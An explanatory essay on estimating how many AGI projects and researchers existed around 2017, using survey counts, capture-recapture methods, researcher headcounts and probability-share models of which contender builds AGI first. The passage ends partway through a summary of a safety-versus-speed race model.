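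This is weak evidence against the guess, though. Somebody who works on AGI in the evenings and publishes no paper, code or website will not appear in any of the sources the researchers searched, so the surveys would look much the same if a thousand such people existed. The surveys show that few lone enthusiasts left a public record of serious work, which is a reason to give the tier a small share of the probability, but we can't infer from them how many people were in it.

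### Later uses of the count

Other writers soon began to cite Baum's total, and some of them gave it as a number of organisations, although he had counted projects. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to a forecasting report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites his survey for the statement that "forty organisations are actively researching it". The textbook *Learning to Play* also gives a figure of over forty organisations. Several of Baum's 45 projects shared an owner or leader with another. Besides the pairs belonging to Microsoft, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Goertzel, Claes Strannegård, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, led one project and took part in another. Merging such entries leaves about 40 independent groups, so the altered figure happens to be roughly right for the projects Baum knew about, but it is too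 low for the 70.

Davidson's forecasting report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), mentions the survey in a footnote as evidence that many groups besides DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to build AGI. Davidson estimated when AGI would arrive without considering how good current AI was. He treated each year of research since 1956 as an attempt to build it, and asked how likely the first attempt was to succeed. In his preferred model, if that probability is 1/N, the chance of building AGI within the first n years is n / (N − 1 + n). His central value was 1 in 300, which gives a 25 percent chance within the first century of research.

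The number of projects does not appear in that formula. The count only helps to justify treating AGI as an ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives this comparison the most weight of the four used to set the first-year probability. The argument depends on the field having several well-funded groups, so 40, 45 or 70 projects would support it equally well. Omissions matter more in a calculation that divides the probability of success among the projects, because a missing project gets no share.

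*The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper on developing AGI by using the brain as a guide, cites the later total more carefully, as "at least 72 projects" at the end of 2020. It adds that the number had changed little since 2017, even though 15 new projects, mostly private, had appeared. This was because 13 others had stopped. Several of those were university projects whose leaders had retired or moved to other jobs, and Microsoft had absorbed another, Maluuba.

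## Estimating the projects and researchers a list misses

At least 70 AGI projects were active in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues treat their totals as lower bounds. To estimate how many more there were, we can compare lists that different people compiled separately, start from the number of AI researchers in the world and narrow it down, or consider what traces a hidden project would leave. None of these methods gives a precise answer for 2017, but they show which of the LessWrong guesses were reasonable.

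### Overlap between lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If two fifths of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about two fifths of all the fish.

This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists of organisations. Suppose one list has n1 projects, another has n2, and m projects appear on both. The fraction of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n2, is an estimate of the fraction of the whole field on the first list, n1 / N. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the size of the field:

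N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one researcher finds 40 AGI projects in conference papers. Another, who has not seen that list, finds 30 by searching company databases, and 12 projects are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 projects. Together the researchers found 58 different projects, so they missed about 42.

The simple formula tends to overestimate when the lists are short, and it gives no answer at all if they have nothing in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

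N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With the same numbers, Chapman's formula gives about 97. Its 95 percent range, by the usual formula, is roughly 65 to 130, which is wide for lists of this length. If the lists shared only three projects, the simple formula would give 400 and Chapman's 317. A fourth shared project would lower the simple estimate to 300.

Both formulas assume that the field does not change between the two searches and that the researchers recognise a project when they see it twice. Neither assumption is reliable for AGI projects. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects had stopped within three years, and some of the others changed their names. OpenCog was on his list as CogPrime, and the Robot Brain Project used to be called Becca. If the researchers in the example failed to match two renamed projects, their overlap would fall to ten and their estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

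The lists must also be independent, so the two GCRI surveys can't be used directly. Fitzgerald and colleagues started from Baum's 45 projects and kept all of them in their total of 70 for 2017. The formula therefore gives 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, the length of the longer list, regardless of how many projects actually existed.

Fitzgerald and colleagues could have produced a usable second list, because they searched two sites that Baum had not used, Crunchbase and GitHub. They report how many new projects they found on each site, but the calculation also requires the number of Baum's projects that appeared there. Suppose they found 15 projects from 2017 that Baum had missed and 10 that he had listed. The estimate would be 45 × 25 / 10, or about 113. With the same 15 new projects but only five from his list, it would be 180.

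Even those figures might be too high. Baum searched where academics publish, whereas Crunchbase lists companies, so a professor's project could easily be on his list but have no chance of being on Crunchbase. Sources that cover different parts of a field overlap less than random samples would, and a smaller overlap produces a larger estimate. Estimating the numbers of companies and university groups separately would be better.

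Fame has the opposite effect, as the LessWrong list of 17 organisations shows. Its compiler wrote it from memory five months before Baum published, so neither list drew on the other. Five of the companies on it had AGI projects by the surveys' rules, and Baum found all five. He missed at least 25 other projects, but an overlap of five out of five would imply that he missed none and that the field had 45. The companies that come to mind in a forum thread are the ones any survey will find, so their presence on both lists reveals almost nothing about obscure startups.

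Another invented example shows how large this error can be. A field has 20 famous projects and 180 obscure ones. Two researchers work separately, and each finds 90 percent of the famous projects and 10 percent of the obscure ones. Each list has 36 projects, 18 of each kind. On average, the lists share about 16 famous projects and 2 obscure ones, 18 in all. The formula gives 36 × 36 / 18 = 72, but the true number is 200. Applied to the famous and obscure projects separately, the formula gives the correct number for each.

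Size is the obvious way to divide the 2017 field, because nearly all the projects Baum missed were small. An overlap estimate should therefore concentrate on small projects. Even then, the result is best read as a minimum, since some small projects are much easier to find than others.

### How many AI researchers there were

Another way to estimate the number of projects is to multiply the number of AI researchers by the fraction aiming at general AI, then divide by the typical group size. Unfortunately, estimates of the number of AI researchers around 2017 differ enormously.

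Some of the lowest estimates came from Element AI, a Montreal startup that sold AI systems to other companies. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) explains how the company made them. In 2017 it said that fewer than 10,000 people had the expertise to create machine-learning systems, but it had looked only at people active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years. In February 2018 it searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a PhD since 2015, mentioned terms such as "deep learning" and had the right programming skills. It found 22,064, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. Including people with earlier PhDs raised the figure to at most 90,000.

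Tencent Research Institute (2017), part of the Chinese internet company, wrote the *Global AI Talent White Paper* with a recruitment site. It estimated that there were 300,000 people in AI worldwide, about 200,000 in industry and 100,000 in universities. Diffbot, an American company that automatically extracts facts from web pages, later counted more than 700,000 people with machine-learning skills.

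| People | Who counted | Who was included |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Tencent Research Institute | People able to lead the field |
| About 5,000 | Element AI, 2018 | Researchers publishing and presenting at the cutting edge |
| Fewer than 10,000 | Element AI, 2017 | People active at academic AI conferences over seven years |
| 22,064 | Element AI, 2018 | Recent PhDs with AI terms and programming skills on LinkedIn |
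| At most 90,000 | Element AI, 2018 | The same, whatever the date of the PhD |
| About 300,000 | Tencent Research Institute | Industry staff, academics and students |
| More than 700,000 | Diffbot, 2018 | Anyone with machine-learning skills |

Conference figures fit the lower half of the table. About 8,000 people attended NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, in December 2017. VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) reports that Element AI later counted 22,400 authors at top AI conferences in 2018, 19 percent more than in 2017. That implies about 18,800 authors in 2017 alone, nearly twice the company's original figure for seven years of conferences. The later count covered robotics, computer vision and language processing, so the original search may have covered fewer conferences.

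Most of the disagreement is about who counts as an AI researcher. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, conclude that no single number is correct, because different kinds of AI work require different skills. They think the Tencent and Diffbot figures include people with only basic machine-learning skills, or even just software skills, while Element AI was trying to count people who could advance the field. Element AI's definition is closer to the one needed to estimate who might build AGI.

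Tencent's industry figure of 200,000 looks especially broad. The white paper counts 2,617 AI startups worldwide in June 2017 and gives about 118,000 employees for those in the United States and China. If the industry figure includes all of these employees, they make up more than half of it, and they include salespeople and accountants. Many of the startups also made chips, robots or drones. The researchers' overall figure of 300,000 is a rough guide at best, because they warn that they worked in a hurry and filled gaps in their data with averages. One of their tables also lists the Allen Institute for AI, an independent nonprofit in Seattle, as part of Microsoft.

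Element AI's figures have their own biases. LinkedIn has few users in China, which helps explain why the company ranked Canada third, with 1,154 researchers. Conference papers undercount people in industry, who have less reason to publish. TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* adds that Element AI's count of authors may leave out private laboratories and independent researchers, the people a search for hidden contenders would want to find. IndustryWeek points out that the company had a commercial reason to make experts look scarce, since firms that could not hire their own were its natural customers.

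Counts based on how people describe themselves can also grow faster than the field. Element AI (2019) put the number of self-identified specialists at 36,524 in early 2019, 66 percent more than a year earlier, while the number of conference authors had grown by only 19 percent in the latest year measured. Some of the difference probably came from people adding fashionable terms to their profiles.

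### From researchers to groups

A sensible starting estimate for the number of people doing serious AI research in 2017 is about 20,000, since the counts of conference authors and recent PhDs are both close to that. The fraction aiming at general AI is much less certain.

The GCRI survey provides a rough minimum. If each 2017 project had a staff in the middle of its size class, the 66 projects below the largest class had about 700 people in total. Adding 400 for DeepMind and 55 for OpenAI gives roughly 1,150, excluding the two large brain-simulation projects. That is between 5 and 6 percent of 20,000, but the comparison is loose because not everyone on those projects was a researcher and some worked part-time.

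The median project of 2017 had 5 to 15 full-time staff, but the projects that Baum missed were mostly smaller, so 5 to 10 people is a fair range for their size.

| Researchers | Fraction aiming at AGI | People per group | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 percent | 10 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 10 percent | 5 | 400 |
| 90,000 | 2 percent | 5 | 360 |
| 300,000 | 0.5 percent | 10 | 150 |
| 300,000 | 5 percent | 5 | 3,000 |

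The fraction in the last row is too large, which is an easy mistake to make. Five percent might be right for active researchers, but a total that includes the staff of drone companies needs a smaller fraction. Applied to that total, 5 percent implies 15,000 people working on AGI, 13 times as many as the survey's projects employed.

The other rows give between 100 and 400 groups. If as many people were working on AGI outside the survey's list as on it, the total would be similar. Another 1,150 people in groups of five would make 230 groups, for a total of 300. This is a guess about people nobody has found, and the true number could be well outside the range. Still, the 1,000 teams in the first LessWrong guess would require a lot of unnoticed research. Even in groups of five, they would need 5,000 people, or a quarter of the world's serious AI researchers.

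The white paper's figures allow a check on this without assuming a fraction of researchers or a group size. Tencent Research Institute counted more than 6,000 academics and 70,000 graduate students in AI at 367 universities. If each academic led a group, with about a dozen students, there were about 6,000 university groups. Adding the 2,617 startups gives about 8,600 teams. For 1,000 teams to have been working on AGI, the share would have had to be nearly one in eight, at a time when few researchers used the term. For the other guess, of 100 professors and startups, the share would have had to be only one in 86. The survey's 60 projects in that tier are about one in 140, so the guess of 100 is quite believable.

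The guess of 1,000 lone enthusiasts counts each person as a group. A thousand people is one in 300 of Tencent's total and one in 700 of Diffbot's, and a hobbyist might not appear in either. If the guess was right, the 67 small or doubtful projects in the GCRI data represent about one enthusiast in 15, which is plausible. But a guess of 500 or 3,000 would be just as easy to defend, since the answer depends mainly on how much someone has to do to count as working on AGI.

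Enthusiasts do less work than you would expect from their number. If 1,000 of them each spent five hours a week on AGI, they would do the work of about 125 full-time staff, less than a third of DeepMind's workforce in 2016. They would also be working separately and would repeat much of each other's work.

### Small groups and the NeurIPS papers

This may understate the long tail of small contenders, whose individual chances are tiny but whose combined chance may not be. In a later forum discussion, one participant looked at the institutions submitting papers to NeurIPS 2019 (the new name for NIPS) and thought that small research groups, especially at universities, had supplied the vast majority. The participant had not added up the numbers and acknowledged that the answer depended on how "small" was defined. Papers written jointly by universities and companies further complicate the count.

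Broader figures support this. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, found that academic institutions produced the largest share of peer-reviewed AI papers in every major country and region. In the United States, companies produced 19.2 percent. These figures cover all of AI rather than one conference, and a university can contain both small groups and very large laboratories, but a handful of corporate laboratories probably didn't write most of the papers.

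This does not show that small groups made most of the progress towards AGI. Another participant replied that most researchers work outside the big laboratories and so publish more papers, that the usefulness of papers could vary by a factor of well over 100, and that all the impressive AI systems so far had come from large laboratories. Small groups' share of the progress depends heavily on how papers are weighted. Suppose small groups wrote 80 percent of the papers. They contributed 29 percent of the value if the average paper from a large laboratory was worth ten of theirs, and 4 percent if it was worth 100.

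Most of these groups were also not trying to build AGI. A group that publishes a better method for training neural networks may help DeepMind more than it helps itself, because DeepMind can read the paper and has far more computing power to apply it. The NeurIPS papers are good evidence that thousands of small groups were contributing ideas to the field, but a contender also has to combine those ideas and build the system.

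### Projects that hide

A survey of public sources cannot include undisclosed projects. The argument in *Open thread, June. 19* that serious AGI builders would keep quiet is less convincing than the counterexamples, such as Goertzel and the inventors of flying machines. Building AGI takes money and talented staff, and announcing an exciting goal makes both easier to attract. OpenAI recruited researchers and donors this way.

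The history of flight is weaker evidence for secret AGI projects than it first appears. The dark horse who won that race was presumably the Wright brothers. They were outsiders, but Wilbur Wright lectured to engineers in Chicago about their gliders in 1901, two years before the first powered flight. They became much more secretive once they had a working aeroplane, and made no flights between late 1905 and 1908 while they looked for buyers. A well-informed list from 1902 could have included them, although it might not have ranked them highly. AGI developers have similar reasons to be open about their existence and secretive about their best results.

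Six of the 70 projects, all with about 15 or fewer full-time staff, had no public presence in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that a similar number may have been hidden in 2020. However, this method counts only hidden projects that later became public, so it misses any team that worked in secret and then gave up.

### Military and government projects

A government could afford a much larger secret project. The compiler of the list of 17 organisations thought it "very likely" that the Chinese government had an AGI project. But the United States, Russia and several other countries have the same geopolitical motive, and a motive is weak evidence that a government has acted on it.

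Fitzgerald and colleagues found military links in ten of the 70 projects of 2017 and nine of the 72 active in 2020. They counted any military funding or collaboration, even for work unrelated to AGI. Most of these projects were university groups doing basic research with money from American agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Two had more practical connections. Cyc, a long-running attempt to give computers common-sense knowledge, had worked for American defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis, and a company connected with the Soar project at the University of Michigan advertised tactical military applications. The two Chinese Academy of Sciences projects acquired their military links only after 2017, by working with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

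One of the 2017 projects was part of a defence laboratory in Singapore, not in a great power. It became inactive when its leader left, which suggests that the government did not consider it a strategic priority. The researchers found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

They also point out that such a programme might be classified, and they did not try to investigate secret ones. How much their result should change someone's mind depends on how likely a programme was to leave public traces. Suppose someone initially put the probability of a large secret programme at 20 percent, and thought the search had a 70 percent chance of detecting one if it existed. Finding nothing should reduce that 20 percent to about 7 percent. For a small programme with only a 10 percent chance of being detected, it would fall only to about 18 percent. These probabilities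 are invented, but they show why the survey is better evidence against a national crash programme than against a classified team of 20 people.

"The Chinese government" is a doubtful entry for a list of contenders. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that central government provided guidance while ministries, companies, university laboratories and local governments pursued their own interests, so China's approach to AI was not top-down and monolithic. Tencent's white paper similarly describes companies as the main force behind China's AI plans, with the state supplying resources and direction. An AGI project with strong government backing might therefore have been listed under Baidu or Tencent.

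### The traces of a large secret effort

In 2017 a government could have hidden a project as large as any then known. Titan, an American government supercomputer in Tennessee, used about 8 megawatts of electricity and had more than 18,000 GPUs, over three times as many as Sutskever thought DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo. An agency with access to such a machine could have matched DeepMind's computing power without buying any chips, and outsiders would have seen only an ordinary supercomputer at work.

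Hiding a leading project is much harder now. The largest AI companies train their models in data centres with 100,000 or more specialised chips. At about a kilowatt each, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Such a site needs power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph and local officials usually have to approve. Only a few companies can design and make the best chips, so suppliers, and often the officials who license exports, are likely to know about an order this large.

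Hiring can also reveal a hidden project. *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* (Chen) reports Tencent's estimate that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could steer the direction of AI research. If a government had quietly hired 50 of them in 2017, colleagues would have noticed them stop publishing and attending conferences. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is weaker evidence of a secret government project today, because commercial AI laboratories also leave much of their research unpublished.

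All these signs would reveal only large projects that use the same methods as the known leaders. A small team with a much cheaper method would need neither the electricity nor the famous staff. Detecting a data centre is also far easier than finding out what its chips are doing. A government that wanted to conceal a major AGI project today could rent space in a well-known company's data centres, where the extra chips and electricity would look like part of the company's normal growth.

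## Turning a list into probabilities

Even with a complete list of contenders, estimating which is likely to build AGI first requires dividing 100 percent of the probability among them. The three-tier guess on LessWrong gave only one figure, 50 percent for Google, so the other shares have to come from judgement. A simple formula helps keep those judgements consistent and shows which of them substantially affect the result.

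### The share formula

Suppose each contender has a constant rate of success, r, and that the contenders are independent, so one's progress doesn't affect another's. A rate of 4 percent a year means a contender has roughly a 4 percent chance of building AGI in any given year, if nobody has built it yet.

Now take a single day. A contender's chance of succeeding that day is its yearly rate divided by 365. The chance that anybody succeeds is the sum of all the rates divided by 365, ignoring the tiny chance of two successes on the same day. If somebody does succeed, the probability that it was contender i is the ratio of these two chances, and the 365s cancel:

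share of i = r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)

Because the rates are constant, the ratio is the same every day, so it is also the contender's share of the whole race.

Suppose Google has a rate of 4 percent a year and two other laboratories have 2 percent each. The rates add up to 8 percent, so the shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If all three rates doubled, the average wait for AGI would fall from 12.5 years to 6.25, but the shares would stay the same. Two people who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can therefore agree that Google's share is 50 percent.

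Economists have used this formula for patent races since 1979, when Glenn Loury published a model in which firms can raise their rates by spending more on research. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, consider what happens when such a race has a deadline. Each firm's chance of winning in time is its share multiplied by the chance that anybody succeeds in time. If R is the sum of the rates and T is the number of years allowed:

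chance of winning within T years = share × (1 − e^(−RT))

With the three laboratories above and a limit of ten years, there is a 55 percent chance that one of them succeeds. The leader has about a 28 percent chance of winning within that limit, and the others have about 14 percent each. If one does succeed, their chances of being the winner are still 50, 25 and 25 percent.

The same formula describes a contest between ideas. In another model that Drugov and colleagues discuss, each contender draws ideas at random from a common pool, and the best idea wins. A contender's chance of winning is the number of ideas it draws divided by the total drawn. A thousand enthusiasts with one idea each would therefore together have the same chance as a laboratory with a thousand ideas. But this assumes that the enthusiasts' ideas are as good on average as the laboratory's, and it leaves out the resources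 needed to turn an idea into a working system.

A tier's share is its number of contenders multiplied by their average rate, divided by the total rate for all contenders. A thousand enthusiasts would have the same combined share as Google if each had a thousandth of Google's rate. Neither the number of enthusiasts nor the poor prospects of each one is therefore enough to judge whether the tier matters.

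### The three-tier guess in numbers

The table uses an illustrative split for the missing shares. It shows Google's figure under both readings, as half of the total or as half of the large companies' 80 percent.

| | Number | Google at 50 percent: tier | Each | Google at 40 percent: tier | Each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Other large companies | 9 | 30 | 3.3 | 40 | 4.4 |
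| Professors and startups | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Lone enthusiasts | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.005 |
| **Effective number of contenders** | | **3.8** | | **5.6** | |

If Google has a 50 percent chance of being first, its rate is 15 times that of another large company, about 330 times that of a startup and 10,000 times that of an enthusiast. These ratios help to check the split. Someone who thinks 10,000 is too low, because an enthusiast has no large computers and only a few free hours a week, should give the bottom tier less than 5 percent.

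The last row gives the effective number of contenders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It is the number of equal rivals that would give the same concentration. Google's squared share is 0.25, the squared shares of the other nine companies add up to 0.01, and those of the remaining 1,100 contenders add up to about 0.0002. One divided by 0.2602 is 3.8, so the guess's field of 1,110 contenders is as concentrated as a race between about four equal rivals.

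This result hardly depends on the invented part of the split. If Google has 50 percent, the sum of the squares is at least 0.25, so the effective number cannot exceed 4, however many others there are. The minimum is 2, which occurs when a single rival holds the other half. If Google has 40 percent, the upper limit is 6.25.

The other LessWrong guess was that about 40 of 1,000 teams had a chance. Its writer didn't say how likely each team was to succeed, but if the 40 teams had equal chances, the effective number would be 40. If the 20 teams using neural networks each had four times the chance of each of the 20 with other ideas, the effective number would still be about 29. So the two guesses differ by a factor of five or more in how concentrated the race was.

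However, the effective number of four measures how unequal the shares are, not how many organisations a regulator would need to watch. In the first version of the split, Google and three other large companies have only 60 percent of the probability. All ten large companies have 80 percent, and the small contenders have the other 20 percent. To cover 95 percent, a regulator would have to watch the hundred professors and startups as well.

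How much an error in the count matters depends on how the estimator arrived at the shares. The surveys found 60 projects in the middle tier rather than 100. If the estimator began by judging that a typical startup has 0.3 percent of Google's rate, a count of 60 reduces the tier's weight from 15 to 9. The weights then add up to 94, so Google's share rises to about 53 percent. If the estimator began by giving the whole tier 15 percent, the new count changes only each member's share. The same applies to the enthusiasts, whose number is far less certain. Tripling them to 3,000 at the same individual rate would raise their tier to about 14 percent and lower Google's share to 45 percent.

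For that bottom tier, a direct judgement about the total seems safer, because multiplying two very uncertain numbers can produce almost any answer.

### Contenders with the same approach

The formula treats the contenders as independent, but in 2017 most of the leading laboratories were relying on deep learning. If deep learning had turned out to be too weak for AGI, they would all have failed for the same reason. Under the formula, bad news about Facebook's research raises Google's share. But if the news is that large neural networks can't learn to reason, it should lower both companies' shares and raise those of contenders using other methods.

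One remedy is to imagine several possible worlds, estimate the shares in each and then average them. Suppose that in one world computing power decides the race, and large firms have 95 percent of the probability. In another, a new idea decides it, and they have only 50 percent. If the first world has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, the large firms' overall share is:

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5 percent

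That is close to the 80 percent in the table, so the table is roughly consistent with these beliefs. Of the small contenders' 18.5 percent, only 3.5 points come from the case in which computing power decides who is first, and the other 15 come from the case in which an idea does. How seriously to take startups and enthusiasts therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that a new idea will matter more than computing power.

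The shares are conditional on somebody building AGI, so each world's weight should be its probability given that somebody does. Suppose a forecaster considers the two worlds equally likely, but thinks AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if computing power is enough and 30 percent if a new idea is necessary. For AGI built by 2050, the weights should be 0.7 and 0.3, not 0.5 each.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when a government could reach AGI quickly through a huge engineering programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They call the period in which this would work a runway and describe three possible worlds. In the first, researchers are already on the runway in 2020, because making existing systems larger is enough. In the second, the runway lies ahead, because more basic research must come first. In the third, there is never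 a runway, because a single cheap discovery suddenly makes AGI possible with existing technology.

They thought it most likely that a runway still lay ahead. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured funding of several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that these companies would have been investing far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was close. This was a sensible test in 2020, but the leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Anyone who accepted the reasoning then should since have given more probability to the world in which computing power decides the outcome.

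Their runway also adds governments, which the three-tier guess left out. Levin and Maas estimated that a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings, each of which took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, would cost about $80 billion a year. They thought only a few governments could afford this. If governments have a 25 percent chance of joining the race, and a 40 percent chance of winning if they join, their overall share is 10 percent. That is three times the share that Facebook or Microsoft has in the illustrative split.

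Averaging also makes the effective number harder to interpret. If two worlds are equally likely and a different contender is certain to win in each, the average shares are 50 percent each and the effective number is two, even though neither world has any competition. The averages look the same whether the race is close or the estimator is unsure which contender has the right approach. To find out how many rivals will compete, it is better to calculate the effective number within each world.

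### New entrants

All these calculations divide the full probability among contenders that existed in June 2017, or at least among types of contender that somebody had thought of, so an organisation founded in 2020 gets no share. The simplest correction is to set aside a share for new entrants and reduce all the others in proportion. Reserving 40 percent, a figure explained below with the evidence on startups, cuts every existing share by two fifths. Google falls from 50 percent to 30, the nine other large companies from 30 to 18, the professors and startups from 15 to 9, and the enthusiasts from 5 to 3.

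The reserve's effect on concentration depends on how many entrants share it, so its size alone does not determine whether the race will become more crowded. If one new organisation takes the whole 40 percent, the effective number is 3.9, almost the same as before, but it rises to about 9 if ten entrants divide the reserve equally.

Anyone who expects AGI soon should reserve less probability for new entrants. Suppose the existing contenders have a combined success rate of 5 percent a year, and after five years new entrants join with the same combined rate. There is a 78 percent chance that nobody has succeeded by then. From that point the two groups are equally likely to win, so the entrants' share is 39 percent. If both groups had a combined rate of 20 percent a year instead, one of the existing contenders would probably succeed before the entrants started, and the entrants' share would be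 only 18 percent.

Reducing every organisation's probability in proportion is convenient but probably leaves the large companies with too much. A new laboratory's founders and senior researchers often come from an older one, which loses some of its ability when they leave. The new laboratory may also follow the same technical approach, so that it mostly wins in cases where the older one would have won. If the entrants took all of their 40 percent from the ten large companies, Google would fall to 25 percent rather than 30, and the small contenders would keep their 20 percent.

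Google could also recover some of the loss by buying entrants, as the guesser expected. If it bought entrants with a quarter of the group's total probability, and the estimator counted their success as Google's, its share would rise from 30 to 40 percent.

### Rates that change over time

A constant rate implies that a laboratory that has worked on AGI for ten years is no more likely to succeed in the next year than it was in its first. This might be reasonable if AGI depends on one lucky discovery, but it is a poor description of a long engineering project.

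Suppose instead that AGI requires ten steps in sequence and that each contender must complete all of them itself. One of two laboratories completes steps at twice the average rate of the other. If there were only one step, the faster laboratory would win 67 percent of the time, as the share formula implies. With ten steps it wins about 94 percent of the time, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many steps.

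The effect on the long tail is much stronger. Suppose one laboratory competes with a thousand enthusiasts, each working at a thousandth of its rate. If AGI needs one step, the enthusiasts as a group win half the time. If it needs two steps and nobody shares results, one enthusiast has to complete both before the laboratory does, and the group's chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Publishing the first step would help the enthusiasts a lot, though the laboratory could read their papers too. Adding up the rates of separate small contenders therefore greatly overstates their share when a project takes many steps, and the 5 percent in the table looks too high.

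Money can also become more useful as a field matures. Levin and Maas point out that the American government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Scientists didn't yet know which problems they needed to solve. Ten years later they could divide the work into tasks that large teams could work on at the same time, such as separating uranium isotopes and designing explosive lenses. Similarly, a forecaster in 2017 could reasonably have given a rich company with no AGI project a rate close to zero for the next few years and a much higher one for the 2030s.

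Rates might rise further once AI systems do much of the research themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of those months. A laboratory following the same path three months behind the leader would be only halfway when the leader finished.

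These figures come from a scenario, not measurements. But if research accelerates this way, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. An estimator should then give the leader at the start of the period a much higher share than its rate a few years earlier would suggest.

### Who joins the race

The number of contenders also depends on who thinks joining is worthwhile. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. It concludes that only the most competitive teams will take part and that the number of competitors is therefore unlikely ever to be very large.

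In the model, a team's chance of winning rises with its own spending and falls with its rivals' spending. Each team also has a figure for how difficult the research is and a ceiling on its chance of winning, which depends on its technology and skills and applies however much it spends. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, the strongest team has a ceiling of 80 percent, and the difficulty is equivalent to $10 billion of rival spending. The team's chance of winning is:

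80 percent × own spending / ($10 billion + everybody's spending)

If the strongest team is alone, it can spend $70 billion before it expects to lose money. At that point its chance of winning is 70 percent, so the expected prize equals the cost. Once the leader is spending that much, a second team with a ceiling of 60 percent does better to stay out, because its first billion would buy a chance of winning worth only about $0.75 billion. The same is true for any other team with a ceiling below the leader's.

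This result depends on strong assumptions. Every team must know how strong its rivals are, be able to borrow as much as it needs, and care only about winning as long as it breaks even. Teams tied for strongest can all take part, but even a slight disadvantage keeps a team out.

The result also changes if the leader wants profit rather than victory. With the same figures, a leader that maximised its expected profit would spend $15 billion, while the second team, still trying to win at any cost it could cover, would spend $35 billion. The second team would then have a 35 percent chance of winning, against 20 percent for the stronger team. In 2017 Google had a profitable business to protect, while OpenAI existed to build AGI, so this version may describe their relationship better than the basic model. In that case, an estimate based only on capability would give Google too high a probability.

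The model poorly predicts the total number of groups working on AGI. Read strictly, it would have predicted one project in 2017, but the GCRI surveys found at least 70. A university group receives funding whether or not it wins, an enthusiast may enjoy the work enough not to mind the cost, and a company can sell what it develops along the way. Naudé and Dimitri allow for such an intermediate prize and find that it leads teams to invest more. The model is more convincing for the few contenders who must spend billions of dollars, because investors are unlikely to give that much to a team that expects to lose.

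One participant in *Open thread, June. 19* was writing an article about why companies and programmers might not work on AGI at all. The reasons included lost sales, legal liability and programmers' fear of losing their jobs. The participant also argued that software companies prefer simple programs that many employees can understand and maintain, and that switching to a complex system that maintains itself would take a large initial effort. Companies would also lose the income from training customers, since an AGI would teach itself what its users wanted.

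The participant saw ways around some of these obstacles. A company might avoid responsibility for an AGI's actions by selling it as an extension of the user's own intelligence, with little knowledge of its own, and leaving the user to train it and gradually trust it with more. If ordinary software stopped being an easy way to make money, the other objections might no longer deter companies.

The commercial objection has turned out to be the weakest, because it assumed that a company would sell each customer a single copy of the system. AI companies instead charge for continuing access, so a system that users never need to upgrade still brings in money every month. The preference for simple software better explains why a firm like Oracle, with a large and profitable business, would leave AGI to others.

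If some contenders never enter, the shares of the others rise. Suppose only three of the nine other large companies ever make a serious attempt. If the remaining contenders keep the same rates, the weights in the first version of the table add up to 80 instead of 100, and Google's share rises from 50 percent to 62.5 percent. Whoever made the guess may already have allowed for this when choosing 50 percent, in which case adjusting again would count it twice.

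### The number of rivals and the risk they take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the number of contenders also affects the safety of what the winner builds. In its model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.6 means a 40 percent risk. Teams can therefore improve their chances of winning by taking fewer precautions.

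It also matters how much capability varies between teams, compared with what a team can gain by neglecting safety. So does enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

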